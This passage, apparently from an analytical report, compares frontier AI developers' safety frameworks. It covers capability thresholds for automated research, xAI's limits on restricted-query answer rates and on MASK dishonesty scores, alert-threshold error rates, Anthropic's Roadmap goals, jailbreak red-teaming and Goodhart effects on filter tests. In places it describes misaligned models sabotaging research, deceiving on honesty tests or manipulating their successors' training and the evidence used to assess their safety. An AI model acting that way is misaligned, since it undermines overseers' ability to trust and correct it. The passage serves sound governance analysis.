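| 81-fold | 2 | Compute triples, and efficiency improves at three times the usual rate |

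Doubling the rate of ninefold growth takes more than 18-fold growth, which is only about 1.3 times as fast as normal. Doubling researchers' productivity would not reach the threshold either, and Anthropic rejected that reading, which would have set a far lower threshold. Even if doubling productivity made efficiency improve twice as fast, it wouldn't by itself supply more chips, so growth would be 27-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress, in which case even 27-fold would be an overestimate.

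The normal rate needs a definition too. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If that fastest rate were 12-fold a year, the threshold would be 144-fold instead of 81-fold.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, covers the case where progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, but AI research assistants keep it steady. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this as reaching the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. The choice fits that purpose, but it means a company could depend on AI for a large part of its research while staying below this part of the threshold. The separate threshold for misaligned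 AI in high-stakes settings therefore has to cover the danger of relying on systems that might sabotage the work.

The factor of two in Anthropic's threshold is exact, but applying the threshold requires many judgements, including how to measure the aggregate capabilities of AI and how to estimate progress in a world without AI researchers. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Writing down the number still helped, because it let readers find the ambiguity before a model came close enough to the threshold for anyone to have a stake in how the ambiguity was resolved.

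### Two indicators inside one OpenAI threshold

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement covers models that can fully automate AI research. OpenAI defines this with two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace has to be sustainable for several months.

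The lagging indicator is the more exact of the two, but it would be met late. If "several months" means three, then at one generation every four weeks OpenAI would have produced about three new generations before the condition was met, or roughly 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The response at this level is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but a halt would be much less useful by then.

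Even the exact part leaves some room for argument, because the time between o1 and o3 depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 about 14 weeks later, in December. It released the full o1 in December 2024 and o3 about 19 weeks later, in April 2025. A fifth of the first interval is just under three weeks, and a fifth of the second is just under four.

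The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, could give a warning in time, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman" in the threshold. An agent might design experiments better than any employee and still choose poor research questions. Since either indicator is enough, OpenAI could not claim that such an agent fell short of the threshold because progress had not yet sped up, but it could dispute whether the agent was superhuman.

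Google sets two thresholds for the same risk. Its acceleration level is entirely lagging, because it requires that a model has already been used to speed up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. Its automation level is based on capability, and a model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger security for the automation level. Separating the two makes it clearer which kind of evidence calls for which response, although "substantially" is vaguer than OpenAI's "one-fifth".

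A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI calls this a "milestone" and says that its investments in safety research, operations and security should have made significant progress by then. High is a threshold because security controls are required at that point, but it also serves as an alert threshold for the Critical level.

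### xAI's numerical limits

xAI writes its limits as test scores. Under its framework of August 2025, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK. The company may have changed these figures since. MASK is a public test that first asks a model a question neutrally to establish what it believes, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether the answer changes.

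These limits are easy to apply. Anyone with access to the model can run MASK, and a score of 55% would clearly fail. Of the five companies' frameworks, xAI's leaves the least room for dispute about whether a model has passed.

These limits are poorly connected to risk because neither depends on what the model can do. The limit on restricted queries applies to a safeguard, and the limit on MASK applies to a propensity. A weak model whose answers are useless to an attacker could meet the same 1 in 20 limit on restricted queries as a strong model whose answers could guide the attacker through making a weapon, although the expected harm from the strong model would be much greater.

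An answer rate of 1 in 20 is also a poor guide to whether a determined user would get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent. Some users would never get an answer however often they tried, while others would find a technique that worked nearly every time.

The rate also depends on the set of queries. Suppose a model answers 40 of 500 difficult queries, or 8%, and fails. If testers add 500 blunt requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and the model passes, though its safeguards haven't improved. A limit on the answer rate therefore needs a fixed description of the queries and of how hard testers try to get around refusals.

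Under xAI's limit for MASK, a model that lied in 49% of the test's scenarios would pass. It is hard to see what threat model would make 49% acceptable and 51% unacceptable. The limit may be best read as a minimum standard that xAI could raise later. It still has some use, because it would catch a model that became much more dishonest.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on capability thresholds for superintelligence and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* that the company sees perplexity as the closest thing to an "IQ" for models and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is exact and takes little compute, but it is even less directly linked to any particular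 harm than xAI's limits are. OpenAI concedes that measures of intelligence don't guarantee control, and the first safeguard it wants developers to demonstrate is adequate monitoring of their systems.

### An alert threshold on 20 tasks

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

An example with invented numbers shows why choosing a threshold is difficult. A developer tests each model on 20 hacking tasks. A model's true success rate is the rate it would show over a very large number of similar tasks. The developer considers a model dangerous if that rate is 60% and safe for now if it is 40%. It raises an alert if a model completes at least 10 of the 20 tasks.

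If each task is an independent trial with success rate *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes is C(20, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 20. Adding these probabilities for *k* from 10 to 20 gives the probability of an alert. The safe model triggers an alert by chance about 24% of the time, and the dangerous model fails to trigger one about 13% of the time.

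| Cut-off (successes out of 20) | Safe model flagged | Dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% | 2% |
| 9 | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | 24% | 13% |
| 11 | 13% | 24% |
| 12 | 6% | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 reduces misses to about 2%, but the developer then raises a false alarm for most safe models. The change avoids a miss for about 11 in every 100 dangerous models and adds a false alarm for about 34 in every 100 safe ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If dangerous and safe models are equally common, the lower cut-off is better when a miss is more than about three times as bad. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 29 times as bad. For a weapons capability, it could easily be far worse than that.

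However, false alarms waste resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% after its models came close to its Critical level for cybersecurity in 2026. A developer that took on that much overhead for most of its safe models would be under pressure to start ignoring its alerts.

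More tasks would reduce both errors. With 100 tasks and a cut-off of 50, the developer would flag the safe model about 3% of the time and miss the dangerous one about 2% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that fails one task will often fail similar ones. Extra tasks also can't make up for poor elicitation.

Whether an alert for the 40% model is a mistake, as the example has assumed so far, depends on when the developer will test again. Suppose success rates rise by 20 percentage points between assessments. A model at 40% today will have a successor at 60% by the next test, so the developer needs an alert now. With a cut-off of 10, it gets one only 24% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 5 raises this to 95%, but also flags 37% of models with a true rate of 20%, whose successors would only reach 40%. Testing twice as often would halve the increase that the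 alert has to cover, which may be better than accepting so many false alarms.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the capabilities it was worried about. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that a buffer could not be predicted confidently with current techniques. It replaced the exact number with a request for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results.

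Google's alert thresholds have become less exact too. In version 3.0, they were levels on its early-warning tests, though for AI research Google could also use information about its own progress. Version 3.1 allows expert assessments and other sources of information for every critical level. Google can also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But unless Google publishes the old level and its reasons for the change, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the threshold because the test was too easy or because the alert was inconvenient.

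### How exact a threshold should be

An exact threshold makes it possible to check whether a developer has followed its policy. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported in a review of its first policy that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could identify it as a breach only because the policy set a specific deadline instead of requiring evaluations "regularly".

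An exact threshold is also harder to change after the results come in, which matters most when a model is close to it. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite was no surprise, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. But the timing is awkward, because every change to a threshold will look as though the company made it with a particular model in mind.

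The meaning of vague wording can shift even when a framework isn't revised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, describes the threshold as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The corresponding part of the framework is stricter, because it requires exploits of every severity level in critical systems. OpenAI presumably applied the stricter definition and simplified it for the public, but readers can't confirm this because the cut-offs weren't published with the announcement.

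The main argument against specifying tests in advance is that they go out of date. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it argued that they might miss emerging risks or be too cautious relative to the level that mattered. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic instead asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time.

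The company has since gone further, saying in its current policy that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, or which mitigations will be needed. It asks instead for a strong argument for safety. It acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks third parties should eventually judge these safety arguments.

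This is an honest description of the state of the science, and inventing a number to look rigorous would be worse. A precise cut-off can suggest that a company knows where the danger begins when it has only chosen a round number. It can also encourage a developer to treat a model one point below the cut-off as safe, though one point means little, as the 20-task example shows.

But broad thresholds are hard to apply when a model gets close to them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold at the time for automated research, but warned that ruling out that the model had reached it took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised to do so for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is much easier than judging whether one has crossed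 the threshold. Google also accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

The arguments for and against exact thresholds mostly concern different things. Tests go out of date, which is a reason to keep particular tests out of a threshold's definition, since the definition has to last for years. But a developer can still set exact cut-offs for its next model, which it will test within months using tests it already has. It could keep the broad definition in its framework and publish the tests, cut-offs and number of tasks shortly before each assessment. If it then decided that a model above the cut-off was still below the threshold, it would have to explain why in writing.

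OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds before testing, but it does not publish them. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, especially in biology, where a description of a test can show an attacker which steps are hard. A developer could give those details to an outside reviewer before testing and publish only that it had done so. This would make the threshold about as hard to change as a public one.

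### What graders found

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could score over 52% by adopting the best practices already present in some framework. Companies could therefore close much of the gap by copying one another, but they would still fall well short of full marks.

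The study found that almost all companies failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. This is compatible with METR's count of eight frameworks that state conditions for halting development, because a company can state a condition without specifying a capability threshold. For example, the condition "We will stop if we lack adequate safeguards" doesn't specify which capability makes the safeguards necessary, or which test result would show that a model has it.

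A company can improve its score by writing down a number, but readers should also check where the number comes from, as xAI's limits show. The scores are based on the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have since published new versions. Anthropic's new version would probably gain credit for defining its research threshold more precisely and lose some for no longer listing the safeguards that future capabilities will require.

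## Targets: the results a developer sets out to reach

Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept most of its plans for future safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of safety work the company wants to finish, with a date for each item. Anthropic describes the items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will openly grade its progress. That makes them targets, so missing one wouldn't be a breach.

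### Four kinds of statement in one policy

Anthropic's policy still commits the company to maintain a Roadmap, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and discuss in those reports any goals that it changed or missed. The company must therefore have goals and report on them, but it has not committed to reaching them.

A recommendation is a statement about what ought to happen, often addressed to others as well as the developer making it. Anthropic lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team create novel weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophic attack significantly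 more likely, even if the attackers have plenty of money and staff. Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations because it fears that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

A developer's plans can differ greatly from its recommendations. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a more capable model to improve future ones. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic itself plans to try a period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposed.

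A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, whether or not anyone wants it to. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. This forecast is hard to check because "plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

Anthropic sometimes mixes commitments and forecasts in a single passage. It writes that it "can and will" maintain the rigor of its current protections, that it hopes and expects them to remain sufficient, and that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Maintaining the rigor is a commitment, because it depends on Anthropic's own work. Anthropic can only forecast whether the protections will remain sufficient, because that also depends on the attackers.

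The labels aren't always consistent either. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic describes the list of company plans as a summary of "commitments", although several of the plans are Roadmap goals. These goals are targets rather than commitments because Anthropic is free to change them, though it says it will strive not to weaken one simply because it couldn't reach it.

### Fixed dates and an uncertain capability

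Every open goal on the Roadmap is due on a calendar date, but nobody knows when AI systems will be able to automate research. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time they can. If automation arrived in February 2027, the safeguards due on January 1 would be ready just in time, but the main security goal wouldn't be due for another five months. If it arrived this December, Anthropic could be on schedule with every goal and still not have the safeguards or the main security goal in place.

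One solution is to tie the goal to an event as well as a date. A developer could promise to have comprehensive monitoring in place by January 1 or before any model reaches an alert threshold for automated research, whichever comes first. This works only if the alert comes early enough to leave time to set up the monitoring.

A developer can also delay the capability. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. InfoCom reports that the company wanted the extra time, at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Amodei denied that a security incident caused the delay.

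### The Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic keeps the results and original wording of its former goals in an archive called *Previous goals*. The table covers these former goals and those still open in late November 2026. Entries for open goals follow the Roadmap's short summaries. Dates without a year are in 2026.

| Goal | Indicator | Baseline | Target | Date | Test of completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
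| Internal red-teaming | Strength of the jailbreaks found | Findings of outside participants | Match or exceed them | January 1, 2027 | Anthropic's report comparing the two | Finished October 6; matched or won 24 of 24 comparisons, won 23 |
| Security research, first step | Projects begun | None | One to three | April 1 | Projects under way, with further goals for each | Two begun, recorded April 2 |
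| Security research, isolated environment | Inventory of components, with costs and timelines | None stated | A finished inventory and preliminary analysis | May 15, later September 30 | The inventory and analysis exist | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Security research, signed outputs | A prototype | None stated | One prototype | September 30 | The prototype exists | Finished |
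| Data retention | An internal report | None | One report, then a new goal or a notice that there won't be one | April 1 | The report exists | Finished March 29; no new goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Published proposals | None stated | "Ambitious" proposals for managing AI risk | July 1 | Publication | Recorded as complete July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Several, including checks of training data and alignment assessments | Existing, less systematic practice | More complete and systematic checks | October 1 | Several, mostly without numbers | Partly met; retired October 19 |
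| Security hardening | Share of listed improvements finished | Not in the summary | A "strong majority" | July 1, 2027 | A count against the list | Open |
| Automated attack investigations | Human work needed per investigation | Not in the summary | Minimal or none | January 1, 2027 | Not in the summary | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | Coverage of records of AI development | Not in the summary | Comprehensive, centralized records that AI analyzes | January 1, 2027 | Not in the summary | Open |
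| Embedded evaluators | A published proposal | None stated | One proposal | December 15 | Publication | Open |
| Pace of AI development | A published proposal | Existing policy framework | A proposal, or reasons for not making one | January 15, 2027 | Publication | Open |

The red-teaming goal had the clearest baseline. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that could do at least as well as all the participants combined. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, using eight questions for each of three generations of the classifiers that screen for biological weapons content. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success and finished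 about 12 weeks early.

This is a strong result, but the 24 comparisons aren't independent, since a system that does well on a question against one classifier will probably do well on it against another. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged the result. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison mentions only biological ones. And beating the best human submission on each question doesn't show that the system finds as many different kinds of weakness as hundreds of people do.

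The first goal for the security research projects was very easy to meet, since Anthropic only had to choose and begin one to three of them, and it began two. In one, it would work out what its main systems would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks. On May 5, ten days before the first phase was due, the company moved the deadline to September 30 because it wanted the staff for its security hardening. By October it had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it would need, but it had given physical security less attention than planned.

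The delay may have done little harm. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The other project also produced a way to verify that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to swap in an altered model unnoticed.

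Anthropic finished its data-retention report three days early. It had promised to follow the report with either a new goal or an announcement that there wouldn't be one, and it chose the announcement. The company says the analysis contributed to a major project on data retention for certain future models. However, the goal was only to write an internal report, while the outcome that matters is better detection of misuse.

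Anthropic retired its alignment goal 18 days after it was due. The goal concerned Claude's Constitution, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments. But it tested its own arguments for the models' alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the parts of the assessments that involved interpretability, but the shortfall was in the other parts, in which it had expressed high confidence.

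Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but the result could mean either that the data were clean or that the check was weak. Anthropic doesn't mention testing the check with planted errors, which would distinguish the two.

Anthropic's original goal was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. Since July, the 90 days have started only when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification. It makes sense for the public text to match the models in use, but the change also gives the company more time to publish.

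Anthropic's main security goal, to finish a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, has different weaknesses. The summary doesn't give a percentage, and the list can grow, as it did in October when the company added work on data centers and computing platforms. If a company has finished 14 of 20 improvements and adds five to the list, the share finished falls from 70% to 56%, though the company is no less secure. More importantly, Anthropic writes that security is about "the strength of the weakest link". An attacker needs only one way in, so the share of improvements finished matters less than whether they close the most serious gaps.

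Anthropic has two versions of its target for internal monitoring. The Roadmap goal is "moving toward" an "eyes on everything" state, while the company's policy lists achieving that state. Anthropic could move toward it by January without being close to achieving it.

Both policy goals were still open in late November. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with unusually deep access to a company. The proposal is meant to cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence. By January 15, Anthropic plans to publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, and either document would meet the goal.

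*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, covers both subjects among five principles for legislation. Amodei called the essay "an early outline", so Anthropic may still need to publish something more detailed to meet the December goal. The timing is good. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The outcome would be a new law, which depends mostly on people outside Anthropic.

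### Whether nonbinding goals work

Mowshowitz objects that goals like these aren't binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He thinks the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic had to build a safeguard even if it turned out to be expensive, or admit that it hadn't. He doesn't mind aspirational goals, but he thinks they only work alongside hard commitments, and he sees none in the policy.

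Anthropic answers that public goals act as a "forcing function" within the company. Many of these goals require people in different departments to prioritize the same work, even when it conflicts with commercial plans, and a published date can help with that. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the new policy preserves this effect, according to Mowshowitz, who disagrees.

As evidence, Anthropic points to the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025. It developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy at the time, under which it treated such safeguards as requirements for launching new models. The example therefore shows that a requirement can force people to coordinate, but not that a goal the company is free to change can do so.

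The Roadmap's record partly supports both sides. Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals in the table. By its own account, it completed five, broadly achieved one after moving the date, and retired one that it had partly met. Mowshowitz's point holds for the last two, because the only consequence under the policy was that Anthropic had to report the changes. In the company's favor, it announced the new date before the old one passed, gave a reason, and then kept to the new date. It also published enough for outsiders to notice what it had left out.

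There is less evidence that the goals changed what Anthropic did. Most of the closed goals called for a report, a prototype or a policy paper, which a single team could presumably produce. When the company declined to set a new goal for data retention, it said other internal processes would provide enough pressure. The same might have been true of the goals it reached. Postponing the pretraining run was probably a larger sacrifice than anything the Roadmap has required so far, but it wasn't a Roadmap goal.

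The forcing function is supposed to matter most for company-wide efforts. The clearest examples are security hardening and the records of AI development, both due in 2027. If Anthropic completes them on time while under pressure to release new models, its argument for the forcing function will be much stronger.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In the measles programme, the target applied to vaccination coverage and the threshold to cases. OpenAI's target and threshold apply to almost the same capability. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it also treats fully automated AI research as a Critical capability. If it reached that threshold, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

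OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the date in autumn 2025, together with a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. The Information described this as a "very specific prediction", but OpenAI calls both goals. Unlike someone who only predicts an automated researcher, a company that aims for one assigns staff and computing power to building it. Anthropic has made a forecast for early 2027, but its own work will also influence the date.

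OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts a system as an intern if it can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. This ratio measures how much the agents run, so it doesn't mean that the organization gets 3.1 times as much research done.

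The success rate on real tasks is better evidence. It generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, because an intern works under direction. But tasks of a few days are longer than these, and the need for steering grows with complexity. OpenAI also doesn't state what success rate would have met the goal, so an outsider would find it difficult to show that the company had missed it.

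OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal without reaching the Critical level. It wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. It writes that, despite the benefits of automated research, rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. However, Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. Supervision wouldn't necessarily keep such a system below the Critical level, because a superhuman research agent is enough to reach it.

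In March 2028, OpenAI would have a reason to call its system good enough to be an automated researcher, but also a reason to say it wasn't good enough to be Critical. Outside judges would help with this conflict. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that, in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators. It proposes that an independent body measure the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, and that OpenAI halt once that length passes two months.

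If OpenAI intends to build the researcher by March 2028, it needs to specify the safeguards for the Critical level before then. Otherwise, its own framework would require it to stop as soon as it succeeded. *Research acceleration* gives a date for the researcher but not for the safeguards. A public target date for the safeguards, such as mid-2027, would show whether they were falling behind while there was still time to slow down.

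OpenAI has been willing to slow down. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company pausing internal training, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. But OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could change the definition of the Critical level before 2028. If the new definition required more than the planned automated researcher can do, OpenAI could meet its target without having to halt.

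### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. A test score is informative because whatever raises it usually also improves the property the test is meant to measure. Under pressure to reach a target, people look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may not improve the property at all. This can happen without cheating, for example when engineers conscientiously fix every failure that a test reveals.

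Suppose a developer's filter blocks 60% of attempts to get help with a weapon, whatever technique the attacker uses. The developer sets a target of 95% on a test of 500 attacks that all use known techniques. Its engineers study the failures and retrain the filter until it blocks 475 of the 500. The filter still blocks only 60% of attacks that use unfamiliar techniques.

The filter blocks 95% of attacks that use known techniques and 60% of those that use unfamiliar ones. If 80% of real attacks use known techniques at first, it blocks 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of them. But attackers share what works, and after a while they all use unfamiliar techniques, which lowers the rate to 60%.

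| | Test score | Real attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% | 60% |
| Just after retraining | 95% | 88% |
| After attackers adapt | 95% | 60% |

The score has risen by 35 points, but the filter blocks no more real attacks than before. The retraining had some value, since some people will give up when the known techniques stop working. But someone who relied on the score would expect one attack in 20 to get through, when eight in 20 do.

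The developer could have caught this by testing the filter on techniques the engineers had never seen, and by replacing those techniques after each round of retraining. It should also count the legitimate requests the filter blocks, because refusing nearly every question about biology is another easy way to reach 95%.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal is less exposed to this problem than a target for a filter's score, because the company gets credit for finding weaknesses. A company could reach a target of few known jailbreaks by not looking very hard. But Anthropic's eight questions would lose their value if engineers tuned the classifiers until the automated system failed on all eight, because a ninth question might still get through. The baseline could also become easier to beat, since a bounty that paid less would attract weaker participants. There is no sign that Anthropic has done either.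 It could guard against both by continuing to run well-paid bounties with new questions.

OpenAI's figures on computing power show how a narrow measure can mislead even when nobody is aiming for it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to these models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much before the restriction, so the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction was meant to improve security, and the figures don't show that it failed. But a regulator using only the allocation to Astra-class models to judge how much OpenAI had slowed down would have seen a fall of more than half.

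Limits create the opposite incentive to targets, because a developer that wants to continue has reason to keep the measured value within the limit while its model becomes more capable. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal to base shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore make its models more capable by improving their reasoning, without getting any closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they are based on internal code. The other tests that OpenAI wants to combine with perplexity would help if they measured what a model can do when allowed to reason at length.

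## Milestones and activities: stages passed and work done

Most of the goals on Anthropic's Roadmap have due dates, but dates alone are a poor guide to when a company should test its models. A company that tests in January and finishes a much stronger model in February would rely on outdated results until the next scheduled test. Developers therefore tie many of their milestones to events in a model's development or to what the model can do.

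### Dates, events and capabilities

A calendar milestone falls on a set date or after a set interval. Staff can plan for it and outsiders can easily check whether the company met it, but its timing does not depend on how much the models have changed in the meantime.

Event milestones require testing when development reaches a certain point, such as the end of a training stage, a given rise in computing power, the first use by employees or the public release. A company that speeds up development therefore has to test more often. The weakness is that the company controls these events, since it chooses when to release a model and often decides whether an update is big enough to count.

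Milestones defined by a model's capabilities are the most closely tied to risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the point where a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. The company aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by that point, and would then start testing for its full thresholds for automated research. A company can only tell that a model has reached such a milestone by testing it, so capability milestones work only if dates or events also prompt those tests.

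The table shows what prompts an assessment, or the publication of one, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.1 of Google's framework.

| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or interval | A Risk Report every three to six months | None for testing models | None for testing models; a review of the framework at least once a year |
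| Training stage | None | A checkpoint during development, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | The end of a post-training run, which prompts a quick comparison with the last version assessed |
| Rise in compute | None, though earlier versions had one | None | None |
| Internal use | An analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees use them | A review before high-risk internal use, for models at the relevant capability levels |
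| Release | An analysis of any model significantly more capable than those already analyzed | Every frontier model, and major changes to how people can use an existing one | A full assessment before the first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk ones |
| Capability reached | An outside review of the Risk Report, if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information | Deeper tests, at the Safety Advisory Group's discretion, when a model may be near Critical | An assessment of how close the model is, once it reaches an alert threshold |

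Many of these triggers depend on words such as "significantly" and "substantially", so a company has to judge how capable a model is to decide whether to test how capable it is. Google deals with this by running a simpler check first. After a post-training run, which refines a model that has finished its main training, staff look at the new version's characteristics and its performance on general benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

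Anthropic's triggers mostly concern when it must publish an analysis, and its policy has less detail on when it must run the tests. The 30-day period for an internal model starts when the company makes its determination, so a slow determination would delay the analysis no matter how long employees had been using the model.

Compute has almost disappeared from the list. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU's AI Act, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

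### First use inside the company

Release is the natural milestone for misuse by outsiders, because before then they would have to steal the model to use it. Google therefore requires its misuse safeguards only for external deployment and relies on security before that.

Misalignment is different because a model can cause harm before its release. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that models used inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence used to assess their safety. If employees use a model for three months before its release, a review at release comes three months late for this kind of risk, and the model may have influenced the evidence that the reviewers read.

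Google now reviews high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, before they begin. Its 2025 framework had applied such reviews to large-scale internal rollouts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The new wording seems better because one team using a model to automate research could create more risk than thousands of employees using it to write emails.

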